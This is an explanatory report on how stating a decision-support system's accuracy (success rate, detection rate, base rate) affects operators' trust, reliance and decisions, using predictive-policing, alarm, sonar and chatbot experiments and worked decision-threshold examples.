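# Showing operators how often a decision-support system is right: effects on trust, reliance and conduct

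## What does it mean to show an operator how often a system is right?

Police forces, hospitals, courts and airports use decision-support systems, software that flags cases, scores them or recommends an action but leaves the decision to a person. That person, such as a patrol officer, doctor, judge or baggage screener, is the system's operator. Many of the flags are wrong, and a common proposal for helping operators cope is to tell them how often the system is right.

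Suppose a forecasting program marks a few small areas of a town as likely places for a burglary today (predicted "hot spots"). A sergeant sends an officer to one of them and tells the officer that 40% of such predictions prove right (a hypothetical figure).

Many people would call this figure the system's "hit rate", but that term has two meanings. In everyday speech, a hit rate of 40% means that 40% of the alerts were right. In signal detection theory, the statistical framework for telling signals from noise, it means that the system caught 40% of the events that happened. Crime forecasters mostly use the technical sense, and Joshi, D'Ath and colleagues (2020) cite ten publications that do so in *Considerations for developing predictive models of crime*, a review with co-authors from the New Zealand Police. But *An Event-centric Framework for Predicting Crime Hotspots with Flexible Time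 Intervals* (2024) uses the everyday sense, defining its "hit ratio" as the share of the ten top predicted hot spots that belong to the true top ten. (The two senses give the same number there because both lists have ten entries.) To avoid confusion, this report replaces "hit rate" with "success rate" for the share of alerts that prove right and "detection rate" for the share of real events that the system flags.

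### The figures in one worked example

An analyst divides a town into 1,000 map boxes. On a given day, 20 of them have one burglary each. The system flags 30 boxes, and 12 of those have a burglary.

| | Burglary | No burglary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 962 | 970 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Six different figures follow from these counts.

| Figure | Technical name | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
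|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Prevalence | Share of all boxes that have a burglary | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |
| Success rate | Positive predictive value, precision | Share of flagged boxes that have a burglary | 12 / 30 | 40% |
| All-clear rate | Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged boxes that have none | 962 / 970 | 99.2% |
| Detection rate | Sensitivity, "hit rate" | Share of burglary boxes that the system flags | 12 / 20 | 60% |
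| False-alarm rate | 1 minus specificity | Share of burglary-free boxes that the system flags | 18 / 980 | 1.8% |
| Overall accuracy | Accuracy | Share of all boxes that the system classifies correctly | 974 / 1,000 | 97.4% |

A vendor could truthfully quote any of these figures, but some make the system look better than it is. Overall accuracy is the most misleading when events are rare. A program that never flagged anything would be right about 980 boxes out of 1,000, or 98%, and so would beat the working system on this measure while being useless. The all-clear rate of 99.2% should be compared with the 98% chance that a box picked at random is clear. The absence of a flag therefore lowers the risk of a burglary from 2% to about 0.8%. The false-alarm rate is also easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false. The same 18 false alarms make up 1.8% of the boxes without a burglary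 and 60% of the alerts.

The success rate also needs a comparison. On its own, 40% sounds poor, since the officer will find the prediction wrong more often than right. But if the base rate is 2%, a flagged box is 20 times as likely as an average one to have a burglary. Crime analysts get the same number by dividing the detection rate by the share of the area flagged. *A Spatio-Temporal Kernel Density Estimation Framework for Predictive Crime Hotspot Mapping* (2020) explains that they do this because the detection rate rises with the area flagged, reaching 100% if the system flags the whole town. The result, called the predictive accuracy index, is 60% / 3% = 20 here. The two calculations are equivalent when all boxes are the same size and none has more than one burglary. Whether a twentyfold increase justifies sending a car depends on the resources the visit uses and what it might prevent.

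Success rate and detection rate are conditional probabilities that run in opposite directions: the chance of a burglary given a flag, and the chance of a flag given a burglary. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for turning one into the other, needs the base rate as well. With detection rate *d*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*,

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

For the example this gives 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.018), or 40%. If only 5 boxes in 1,000 had a burglary, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the success rate would drop to about 14%. The 40% therefore describes the system in a particular place and period, and a police force that took over the program from a town with more frequent burglaries could not assume the same figure. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give a starker example from airport security. Their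 hypothetical detector catches 95% of threats and stays silent for 95% of harmless bags, but if only 1% of bags contain a threat, just 16% of its alarms are real.

### A figure for the system and a score for the case

The sergeant's 40% is an average over many predictions, so it gives the officer no reason to visit one flagged box before another. A confidence score is an estimate for a single case. The system might give 10 of its 30 flagged boxes a 60% chance of a burglary and the other 20 a 30% chance. If those scores are accurate, 6 boxes in each group will have a burglary, which is 12 out of 30, the same 40% overall. Accurate scores carry more information than the average, but checking their accuracy requires a record of outcomes at each level of the score. Some alarm systems offer a coarse version. Du and colleagues describe "likelihood alarms", which replace a single alert with grades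 such as "caution" and "warning", where "warning" means a higher probability of a real target.

Stated accuracy is the figure someone gives operators, whichever of the six it is. It can also differ from observed accuracy, which is how often the system proves right in the cases operators come across themselves. An officer who has visited only a handful of flagged boxes may have seen a rate far from 40%, even if the sergeant's figure is correct.

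### Trust and reliance

People who propose showing operators how often a system is right hope to change how operators regard the system and what they do with its output. Researchers treat these as separate outcomes. The first is trust, which *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Much of the field still uses this definition. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how much they trust the system. Du and colleagues had participants mark a line running from no trust in the detector to absolute trust, and converted the mark to a score between 0 and 100.

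Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's advice. A system that raises alerts also gives advice by staying silent, so research on alarms divides reliance into two kinds. Compliance means acting on an alert. Reliance on silence, which alarm researchers often call simply "reliance", means treating the absence of an alert as an all-clear, without checking. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, students kept a simulated swarm of drones on course while a detector searched the drones' photographs for threats. They could look at the steering display or the photographs but not both at once, so every check reduced their control over the swarm. The researchers measured compliance as the share of alerts that a participant reported without opening the photographs, and reliance on silence as the share of silent trials in which the participant neither reported a threat nor looked.

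This way of counting compliance is strict, because it excludes participants who looked at the photographs after an alert and then reported the threat. Compliance has to be defined differently for the patrol officer, because driving to the flagged box is both acting on the alert and checking it. For the officer, the equivalent of relying on silence would be leaving the other 970 boxes unpatrolled.

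Studies of advice, in which a system recommends an answer and a person decides, usually measure agreement and switching. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the system's. Its weakness is that the person may have held the same view all along. For this reason, 20 of the 22 such experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) had participants decide before seeing the advice, then let them revise. Researchers can then compute the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the system's answer.

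Neither the agreement fraction nor the switch fraction takes account of whether the advice was right. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is overreliance, and rejecting it when it is right is underreliance. In an invented example, an operator makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and agrees with the system from the start in 60 of them. In the other 40, the system is right 25 times and the operator 15 times. The operator switches to the system's answer in 20 of those 25 cases, but also in 9 of those 15. The agreement fraction is 89% and the switch fraction is 72.5%. Both look healthy, but although the operator switched in 80% of the disagreements where the system was right, they kept their own answer in only 40% of those where it was wrong. Raees and Papangelis found these last two measures, called relative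 AI reliance and relative self-reliance, in about half of the experiments they reviewed.

Researchers do not agree on where overreliance begins. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists three tests in current use. Under the first, reliance may count as excessive when people accept advice more often than the system is accurate. Under the second, it may count as excessive when they accept wrong advice more often than right advice. Under the third, it is excessive when people follow wrong advice they would have done better without more often than they follow right advice they needed. In the example, an officer who visited every flagged box would have an acceptance rate of 100% against a success rate of 40%. The first test would count this as overreliance even if every visit was worth making. It ignores how serious each kind of mistake is and whether the operator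 can tell good alerts from bad ones before acting, which the officer often cannot.

### Why ratings and behaviour come apart

Trust and reliance are less closely related than the standard account suggests. In that account, which *How Can I Trust You?* summarises for drivers of automated cars, people base their trust on how well they think the automation performs, and their trust then guides how much they use it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low. A fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a moderate correlation (r = 0.425), which means that differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Oddly, the correlations the paper reports within groups that had seen different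 kinds of explanation were negative.

Du and colleagues found that people can report similar trust in a system but rely on it very differently. Each group of participants received a different kind of accuracy figure for the same detector. With the less reliable version of the detector, one group gave an average trust rating of 53 out of 100 and, when the detector was silent, did not check for themselves in 84% of cases. Another group gave a rating of 59 and did not check in 38%. Only the difference in behaviour was statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that the trust measure may partly explain this, since a single line from no trust to full trust may be too crude to detect what changed.

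But there are also reasons for a real gap between trust and reliance. One is task difficulty, which *Transparent systems, opaque results* says has two opposing effects. People rely on the automation more when a task is hard because they doubt themselves, but they also see it make errors on hard cases, which lowers their trust in it. Convenience and social ease also contribute. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little faith in AI systems' competence but used them heavily. They trusted human experts more but consulted them less. Finally, some operators use the system because their employer requires it.

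In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found a gap between stated trust and reliance within a single session. Undergraduates discussed science and logic questions with a chatbot, which in one condition argued for the wrong answer four times in a row. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 61% of them still adopted the chatbot's answer, against about 40% who would have changed their minds by chance. Yet when asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, the same group gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7. The 61% is probably high for ordinary advice, because the students had felt especially unsure about the fifth question and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible. Even so, people's stated willingness to rely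 on a system is a poor substitute for a record of what they do, so a study showing that an accuracy figure lowered operators' trust ratings does not show that it changed their decisions.

### The reason for showing the figure

Operators who do not know how often a system is right have to guess, and they can rely on it too much or too little. An officer who thinks a crime is almost certain in a flagged box may treat anyone walking through it as a suspect. One who has been to three empty streets in a row may dismiss the program, although the places it flags have 20 times the usual risk. Du and colleagues present disclosing how often the system is right as a remedy for both errors, which they describe as unjustified dependence on automation and too little dependence on it.

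In a further experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who were not told a chatbot's accuracy learned from experience how far to rely on it, but only when they found out the correct answers. With that feedback, participants adopted the final answer of a chatbot that was always right 67% of the time and of one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that chance could account for. Solving reasoning puzzles with a talkative chatbot is quite different from reading a map with coloured boxes. But many operators work without prompt feedback, and some never learn whether an alert was right. A stated accuracy figure could in principle give them information that their own experience does not.

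## How should an operator act on a 40% success rate?

A success rate cannot settle what to do until the operator also weighs what the action might gain and lose. Let *B* be the gain from acting on a true alert and *C* the loss from acting on a false one, both compared with doing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the alert is true, acting pays on average when

$$pB > (1-p)\,C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

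The fraction on the right is the action threshold. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same formula for doctors deciding whether to give a treatment that helps people with a disease and harms people without it. The formula can also be used to infer how someone weighs the two possible errors from the threshold they choose. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man wants a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer is at least 20%, which implies that he regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

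Suppose the officer's sergeant says that 40% of predicted hot spots prove right (still a hypothetical figure). Driving through a flagged box takes a few minutes and might prevent a burglary, so let *B* be 5 and *C* be 1. The threshold is 1/6, or about 17%, and at 40% each pass gains 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units on average. Searching someone in the box may achieve little even when the alert is true, and it does real harm to an innocent person, so let *B* be 1 and *C* be 3. The threshold is then 75%, and each search based on the alert alone loses 1.4 units on average. This understates the loss, because 40% is the chance of a burglary somewhere in the box that day, and the chance that a particular passer-by is the burglar is far smaller.

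The 40% figure should therefore change a decision only when it moves the operator's estimate across the threshold for that decision, not reduce trust in the system across the board. An officer who had assumed that 80% of predictions were right should keep driving through the flagged boxes as before, but should no longer think that a flag can justify a search. An officer who had assumed 10% should start driving through them. The threshold is 50% only when *B* and *C* are equal.

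*B* and *C* are hard to set. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the weighing of the two harms as subjective and likely to vary between clinicians and between patients. A patient can tell the doctor how much an unnecessary biopsy would matter, but the person an officer searches has no say in the officer's value for *C*. A police force that announces a success rate without discussing the stakes leaves each officer to choose a threshold privately.

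Many operators can also check an alert before acting on it. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for when a doctor should do nothing (below the lower one), order a test (between them) or treat (above the upper one). In a simplified version, a check is always right and subtracts *k* from the outcome. Checking is better than doing nothing when *p* is above *k*/*B*, and better than acting at once when *p* is below 1 − *k*/*C*. With the stakes of the search and a check that subtracts 0.1 units, the thresholds are 10% and about 97%, so a 40% alert falls well between them. Checking first and acting only if the alert is true gains 0.3 units on average, while acting at once loses 1.4.

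### Following 40% of the alerts

Some people respond to a 40% success rate by following about 40% of the alerts, which psychologists call probability matching. An operator who cannot tell true alerts from false ones gains nothing from this, even though it feels like a sensible compromise.

Suppose both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and 40 of 100 alerts are true. An operator who matches the success rate by following 40 alerts at random will, on average, follow 16 of the true ones and reject 36 of the 60 false ones, making 52 correct decisions. Rejecting every alert gives 60. Matching is also a poor strategy when the stakes are unequal. With the values for the patrol pass, it skips 60% of the visits and so loses 60% of the available gain. With the values for the search, it leads to 40 searches that should not have happened. If the operator cannot tell the alerts apart and it is right to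 act on one, it is right to act on all of them.

In the typical laboratory task, which *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) describes, participants predict the next light in a random sequence of red and green, where red has a fixed probability. Always predicting the more frequent colour would be right most often, yet many people match the probabilities, predicting each colour about as often as it appears. The paper credits Gaissmaier and Schooler with one explanation, that people are looking for patterns, which is useful in natural settings where events often depend on earlier ones. *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition* (2015) cites work by Shanks and colleagues in which people moved to the best strategy when they had large financial incentives, regular and meaningful feedback or extensive training. Matching can be rational when several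 searchers compete, as *Competitive Search with a Faulty Satnav (GPS)* (2026) shows for rivals with an unreliable navigation aid, but that reason does not apply to an officer deciding alone about one alert.

In the classic experiment with alarms, *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the expected share of true alarms, and about 10% used an all-or-none strategy.

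Later experiments make matching look less universal. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students do mental arithmetic while supervising quality control in a simulated chemical plant. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. The students practised on 100 cases with feedback, and the researchers then showed them the alarm's actual record. Each correct decision earned two points and each wrong one lost two, which puts the threshold for acting on an alarm at 50%.

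The average response rates in the groups at 50% or below looked like almost perfect matching, but hardly any individual student appeared to be matching. Of the 35 students in those groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 3 followed practically all of them and 16 followed some and ignored others. Seven of these mixers were in the 50% group, where mixing scores as well on average as any other strategy. The mixers also tended to follow more alarms than matching would predict. Those in the 50% group, for example, followed 66%.

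It is not clear why Bliss and colleagues found so much more matching. The students in the later experiment had a cash bonus, practice with feedback and an exact statement of the alarm's record. Shanks and colleagues saw people abandon matching under similar conditions. Even so, some of the students kept responding to alarms they knew were mostly false. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these students were reluctant to ignore an alarm.

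### The cry-wolf effect

The students who ignored nearly every alarm showed an extreme form of the cry-wolf effect, in which repeated false alarms lead people to respond slowly or not at all. Manzey and colleagues report an earlier finding by Getty and colleagues that people still responded quickly when 39% of alarms were true, but much more slowly when only 25% were.

Ignoring alarms was often the right choice in this experiment, though researchers usually treat this "cry-wolf effect" as a failure. When fewer than half of the alarms were true and either kind of mistake lost two points, ignoring them all gave the highest expected score. It also left more time for the arithmetic, which earned points too. The same policy is dangerous where a missed event is much worse than a wasted response. With the values for the patrol pass, ignoring alerts that are right 40% of the time loses 1.4 units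 per alert. For dangerous settings where operators cannot check alarms, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring them to respond to every one, as airlines already do for collision-avoidance alerts in the cockpit.

Giving people a way to check the alarms nearly eliminated the effect. In the second experiment, with 80 new students, a check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not do the arithmetic. Nobody ignored more than 90% of the alarms. Students checked most alarms in every group except the one where 90% were true, in which they most often responded without checking. Students in the group where only 10% were true checked almost every alarm, although the researchers had expected them to stop checking because there was little uncertainty left. Because they checked, they made the best decisions of any group, with 98% of their decisions on alarms correct, against 87% in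 the 90% group.

Checking alarms took time away from arithmetic. Students in the groups at 50% or below completed about 61 arithmetic orders per block when they could check, compared with 75 when they could not. A rough calculation from the experiment's figures suggests that the 10% group checked too much. In that group, checking an alarm instead of ignoring it gained 0.4 points on average, while eight seconds of arithmetic was worth a little over one point. In the 30% group the gain was 1.2 points, so checking roughly made up for the lost arithmetic.

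In a third experiment, making the check take about 14 seconds changed little. In a fourth, the researchers added another task and the cry-wolf effect partly returned, with 3 of the 12 students in the 10% group ignoring more than 90% of the alarms. At 30% and 50%, checking remained the most common response. If a system is right 40% of the time, an operator who can check its alerts and has a reasonable workload is therefore more likely to check them than to ignore them. But the participants were students in a simulation that lasted well under an hour, and they knew that someone was recording their decisions.

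### Adding the operator's own evidence

Operators often see something for themselves that bears on whether an alert is true. Bayes' rule has a convenient form for combining the two, which uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of the observation if the alert is true}}{\text{chance of the observation if the alert is false}}.$$

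An operator should start from the 40% success rate, not from the 2% that applies to an average box, because the 40% already includes the base rate. It corresponds to odds of 0.4 to 0.6, or about 0.67. If the officer then sees a man trying door handles, and this is three times as likely when the alert is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 2 and the probability to 67%. If the officer instead sees something one third as likely when the alert is true, such as a street full of neighbours at a party, the odds fall to 0.22 and the probability to 18%.

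Both observations move the probability a long way, but neither changes the decisions in the example. At 67%, the alert is still below the 75% threshold for the search. The officer would need an observation at least 4.5 times as likely when the alert is true as when it is false to reach that threshold. At 18%, the patrol pass is still just worth making.

The calculation fails if the alert caused the suspicion. Suppose an officer who knew nothing of the prediction would notice someone "loitering" in 30% of boxes with a true alert and 10% of boxes with a false one, a ratio of three. An officer who expects a burglar may see loitering in 60% of boxes of either kind, so the ratio is one and the probability stays at 40%. If the officer still treats the observation as independent confirmation, they count the alert twice and raise the estimate to 67%. Officers make the same mistake when they add a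 fact that the program has already used, such as last week's burglary on the same street.

One remedy is to record the person's judgement before they see the system's output. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues that combining independent human and AI judgements can produce better decisions than showing people the AI's advice and letting them decide. This is possible for a radiologist, who can read a scan before seeing the software's result, but not for a patrol officer who is in the flagged area only because of the alert.

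It is doubtful that people combine evidence in anything like this way. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, found patterns that models based on likelihood ratios (the fraction in the formula above) failed to capture. Participants also differed in how they updated. The paper suggests that stating an AI system's overall accuracy may do little to change how people use each recommendation if they already have a roughly correct idea of it.

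### Following at the right rate

An operator who follows a system as often as it is right may still make many wrong decisions. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) show in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* that if a system is right 66.7% of the time and a user follows it 66.7% of the time, the share of final decisions that are correct can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

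For example, a system might be right in eight of twelve yes-or-no decisions, and the operator might follow it in eight. At best, the operator follows the eight correct recommendations and overrides the four wrong ones, getting all twelve decisions right. At worst, the operator follows all four wrong recommendations and overrides four correct ones, getting only four decisions right. An operator who chose at random which eight to follow would get 55.6% right on average, compared with 66.7% for following the system every time.

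Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the general result for a system with accuracy *a* above 50% and an operator who follows a share *A* of its recommendations. Their formula has three cases, which reduce to one line:

$$|A + a - 1| \;\le\; \text{joint accuracy} \;\le\; 1 - |A - a|.$$

If advice is right 70% of the time and an operator follows 70% of it, the operator could be correct in 40% to 100% of cases, and one who cannot tell good advice from bad should expect 58%. If alerts are right 40% of the time and an operator follows 40% of them, the range is 20% to 100%, and an operator who chooses blindly should expect 52%. An auditor who looked only at how often the alerts were followed could not distinguish an operator who chooses blindly from one with perfect judgement.

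Improvements in accuracy can be just as ambiguous. In a hypothetical example from Schoeffer and colleagues, users follow a 70%-accurate system half the time, cannot tell when it is right, and reach 50% accuracy. Two kinds of explanation each raise that accuracy to 60%. With one, users follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. With the other, they follow 90%, and every override is a mistake.

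Selective following can also reduce accuracy because it takes time. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) describes a hypothetical person who is right 60% of the time alone and has an aid that is right 70% of the time. The person considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it, but the accepted half is no more accurate than the rest. Considering the advice leaves less time to solve the problem, so the person is right only 40% of the time after rejecting it. Overall accuracy is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%, which is lower than that of the person or the aid alone.

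### How much the operator loses, and why

The usual definition of appropriate reliance depends on hindsight. An officer who drives to a flagged box and finds nothing has followed a wrong alert, but the drive was still the right decision because the 40% success rate is above the 17% threshold. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure based on what the operator could have known at the time.

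They define reliance as the probability that the operator chooses the system's recommendation when the two disagree, which matches the definition of the switch fraction. They then compare the operator's average payoff with three others. The baseline is the payoff from the better of two blanket policies, always following the system or always keeping one's own answer. The benchmark is the payoff of a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations and chooses between them. The third is the best payoff a rational decision-maker could reach while following the system exactly as often as the operator did.

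The operator's shortfall from the benchmark then splits into reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is the most that combining the person and the system could add.

The invented operator from the previous section switched to the system's answer in 29 of 40 disagreements. Suppose that 24 of the 40 disagreements were routine cases, in which the system was right 21 times, and 16 were unusual ones, in which it was right only 4 times.

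| Way of deciding | Times the system's answer is chosen | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: always follow the system | 40 | 25 |
| The operator | 29 | 26 |
| Best possible with 29 follows | 29 | 30.5 |
| Benchmark: follow only in routine cases | 24 | 33 |

The operator lost 2.5 correct decisions by following the system too often (33 minus 30.5) and 4.5 by following it in the wrong cases (30.5 minus 26). These losses are about 31% and 56% of the eight decisions between baseline and benchmark. Telling this operator to rely on the system less would address the smaller loss. The operator mainly needs to know that the system is weak on unusual cases.

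Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow it more often than was optimal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on questions where they should have used their own. In another experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, people who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's followed it at a better rate, which lowered their reliance loss, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it, which raised their discrimination loss.

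An overall success rate is better suited to correcting reliance loss than discrimination loss, because it is the same for every alert and so cannot by itself show which ones to follow. The two losses are not completely separate, though. In a reanalysis of an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, Guo and colleagues found that people who saw the AI's accuracy had lower discrimination loss than people who saw highlighted words as an explanation, but similar reliance loss. This may be because people compare the accuracy figure with their own confidence in each case, deferring when they are unsure and keeping their answer when they are not.

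The measure requires a record of what operators would have decided without the system, and it assumes a choice between two recommendations. It is better suited to a doctor who makes a diagnosis before consulting the software than to an officer who had no opinion about a map box until the system flagged it. For that officer, the action threshold is more practical. If a visit is worth making when an alert has a 17% chance of being right, and the alerts are right 40% of the time and all look alike, the officer does best to follow every one.

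## Does stating a system's reliability change trust and reliance?

In several experiments, operators who were told how often a system was wrong trusted it more than operators who were not told. The effect on what operators did with the system's advice was less consistent, and few of the experiments found better decisions.

### Expecting too much, then too little

In *The perceived utility of human and automated aids in a visual detection task*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) showed participants 200 slides of military terrain and asked whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. As Du and colleagues describe the experiment, each participant had help from either an automated or a human aid. After the last slide, the researchers told half of the participants how many errors the aid had made. Everyone then rated the aid's performance and decided whether to rely on it for 10 slides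 drawn at random from the 200. Participants who knew the number of errors rated the aid's performance higher, whether it was automated or human.

Participants probably rated the aid better because they had thought it was worse than it was. The figure came too late to change how they worked with the aid during the 200 slides, so it could only correct their memory of how well the aid had performed. The better ratings do not show that participants became more willing to use the aid's answers, which the choice about the 10 slides was meant to measure.

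Further experiments with the same task suggest why people might remember an aid as worse than it was. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) found that students at first considered the automated aid trustworthy and reliable, but distrusted even reliable aids after seeing them make errors. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) connect this kind of reaction with a "perfect automation" schema, the expectation that a machine will perform flawlessly. People who expect this give each error too much weight and underestimate the system.

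If an aid is right in 83% of cases, an operator who notices every mistake has an 84% chance of seeing at least one in the first ten cases. To an operator who expected perfection, the aid then looks broken, even though it is working as designed.

Telling operators how reliable a system is can raise their trust in it, even though the figure discloses that the system is imperfect. If operators hear the figure before they start, they know that some errors are normal. If they hear it after they have become disillusioned with the system, it may correct an estimate of its reliability that has fallen too low.

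More trust is not always an improvement. In the 2003 studies, Dzindolet and colleagues found that students kept their trust in the aid if they were told why it might err. The explanation also made them rely on the aid more, even when the trust was unwarranted. Knowing why a system makes mistakes can make the mistakes seem excusable without showing the operator how many to expect.

People may underestimate a system's reliability even when told the correct figure. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) had participants run a simulated warehouse with an automated aid that was right 75% of the time. They told some participants that it was right 60% of the time, others 75% and others 90%. According to Zhang and colleagues, the groups told 60% and 75% underestimated the aid's reliability, while the group told 90% gave more accurate estimates. *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a doctoral dissertation by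 Schuler (2024), reports that the figures had no effect on how often participants followed the aid.

### Gauges, soldiers and drones

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, found no clear benefit from disclosing reliability. In a flight simulation, participants had to keep a target on course, manage fuel and watch a set of gauges at the same time. The automation was supposed to reset any gauge that showed an abnormal number, but it sometimes failed and the participant had to step in. The researchers told participants that the automation's reliability was either "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%". Du and colleagues classify this as a detection rate, because it described the share of faults that the automation caught, and report no evidence that the information improved trust or task performance.

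The experiment is weak evidence that disclosing reliability has no effect. Bagheri and Jamieson compared their participants, who were all told the system's reliability, with participants in an earlier study who had not known it. Differences between the two studies' participants or procedures could have hidden an effect. The wording was also vague, since "slightly above 50%" could mean 49 failures in 100 faults or 40. The result may also depend on the kind of figure, since a detection rate is harder to act on than a success rate.

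In *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) asked participants to tell friendly soldiers from enemies, in some conditions with an aid that identified people on their own side. The aid was always right when it marked a soldier as friendly, but a soldier it marked as "unknown" could be hostile, friendly or neutral. The researchers tested versions that were 67% and 80% reliable, and told half of the participants the success rate.

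The label "unknown" looks the same in both versions, but participants should not rely on it equally in both. If 67% of the soldiers marked "unknown" are hostile, a participant who fires at all of them will shoot 33 non-enemies for every 100 soldiers shot. If 80% are hostile, the number falls to 20. Uninformed participants can learn which version they have only by using it. Du and colleagues report that disclosure positively influenced both trust and reliance, and Schuler describes the informed participants' reliance as more appropriate.

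A follow-up study, *Beyond identity* (Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, 2011), compared four ways of displaying reliability figures: a pie chart or a random mesh, either integrated with the aid's other output or kept separate. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately, and were better at telling friend from foe, with integrated displays than with separate ones and with the mesh than with the pie chart. The study had no comparison without a figure, so it does not show how much the displays helped. It does suggest that the way a figure is presented can change its effect.

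*Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) provides the clearest example of improved performance. Participants supervised four drones using software that identified targets as enemy or friendly. The informed participants knew the software's overall accuracy, which the researchers called its "corrected identification rate". Du and colleagues report that these participants tended to use a more appropriate strategy and performed the task better.

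Walliser and colleagues were interested in system-wide trust, the tendency to trust or distrust a set of machines as a whole instead of judging each one. This is a problem when the machines differ in reliability. Suppose one drone is right 95% of the time and another 60%. An operator who trusts both equally will check the good drone too often and the bad one too rarely. A separate figure for each drone would show the operator where checking is most useful. A single rate for all four drones could at most change how much the operator checks overall.

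### Mines in sonar images

Navies use software to pick out mine-like objects in sonar images of the seabed. Missing a mine is so dangerous that they accept many false alarms in return for a high detection rate. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested whether telling operators about those false alarms helps.

The participants were 70 adults from the Dalhousie University community in Canada, with an average age of 20. They played the commander of a warship about to enter uncharted waters. For each sonar image, they clicked on the place where they saw a mine or on a box labelled "NO MINE". After a practice round with feedback, each participant completed two rounds of 50 images without help and two rounds of 100 images with an automated aid, which drew a rectangle around anything it identified as a mine. Half of the images in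 every round contained a mine.

Each participant used the aid at two settings, half starting with one and half with the other. The settings changed the kind of mistake the aid made but not the total number. The success and all-clear rates below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Low false-alarm setting | High false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines flagged, out of 50 | 39 | 45 |
| False alarms in 50 mine-free images | 6 | 12 |
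| False-alarm rate | 12% | 24% |
| Overall accuracy | 83% | 83% |
| Success rate | 87% | 79% |
| All-clear rate | 80% | 88% |

All participants heard that the aid was not entirely perfect and that its number of false alarms could change. They also saw examples of its correct answers, false alarms and misses. The experiment therefore compared people who all knew that the aid made mistakes. The difference was that the informed group also heard a short script before each round with the aid.

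According to the script, the commander had set the device's sensitivity to high or low, and the aid would probably give a false alarm on 24% or 12% of trials, respectively. But those rates applied only to the mine-free images, which made up half of the total, so the aid gave a false alarm on 12% of all trials at the high setting and 6% at the low one. A participant who took the script literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as the aid produced.

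According to the script, the setting also affected how many mines the aid might detect. In the printed version, the order of the alternatives pairs the 24% setting with "fewer" mines, although the aid found more at that setting. This may be an error in the paper and not in what participants heard. The script did not mention that the aid was right in 83% of trials.

The informed group rated the aid higher on a trust questionnaire, despite the exaggerated false-alarm figures. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = .040) but small, accounting for about 6% of the variation in ratings. Trust did not differ significantly between the settings in either group, although Knocton and colleagues had also expected participants to trust the aid less at the high setting.

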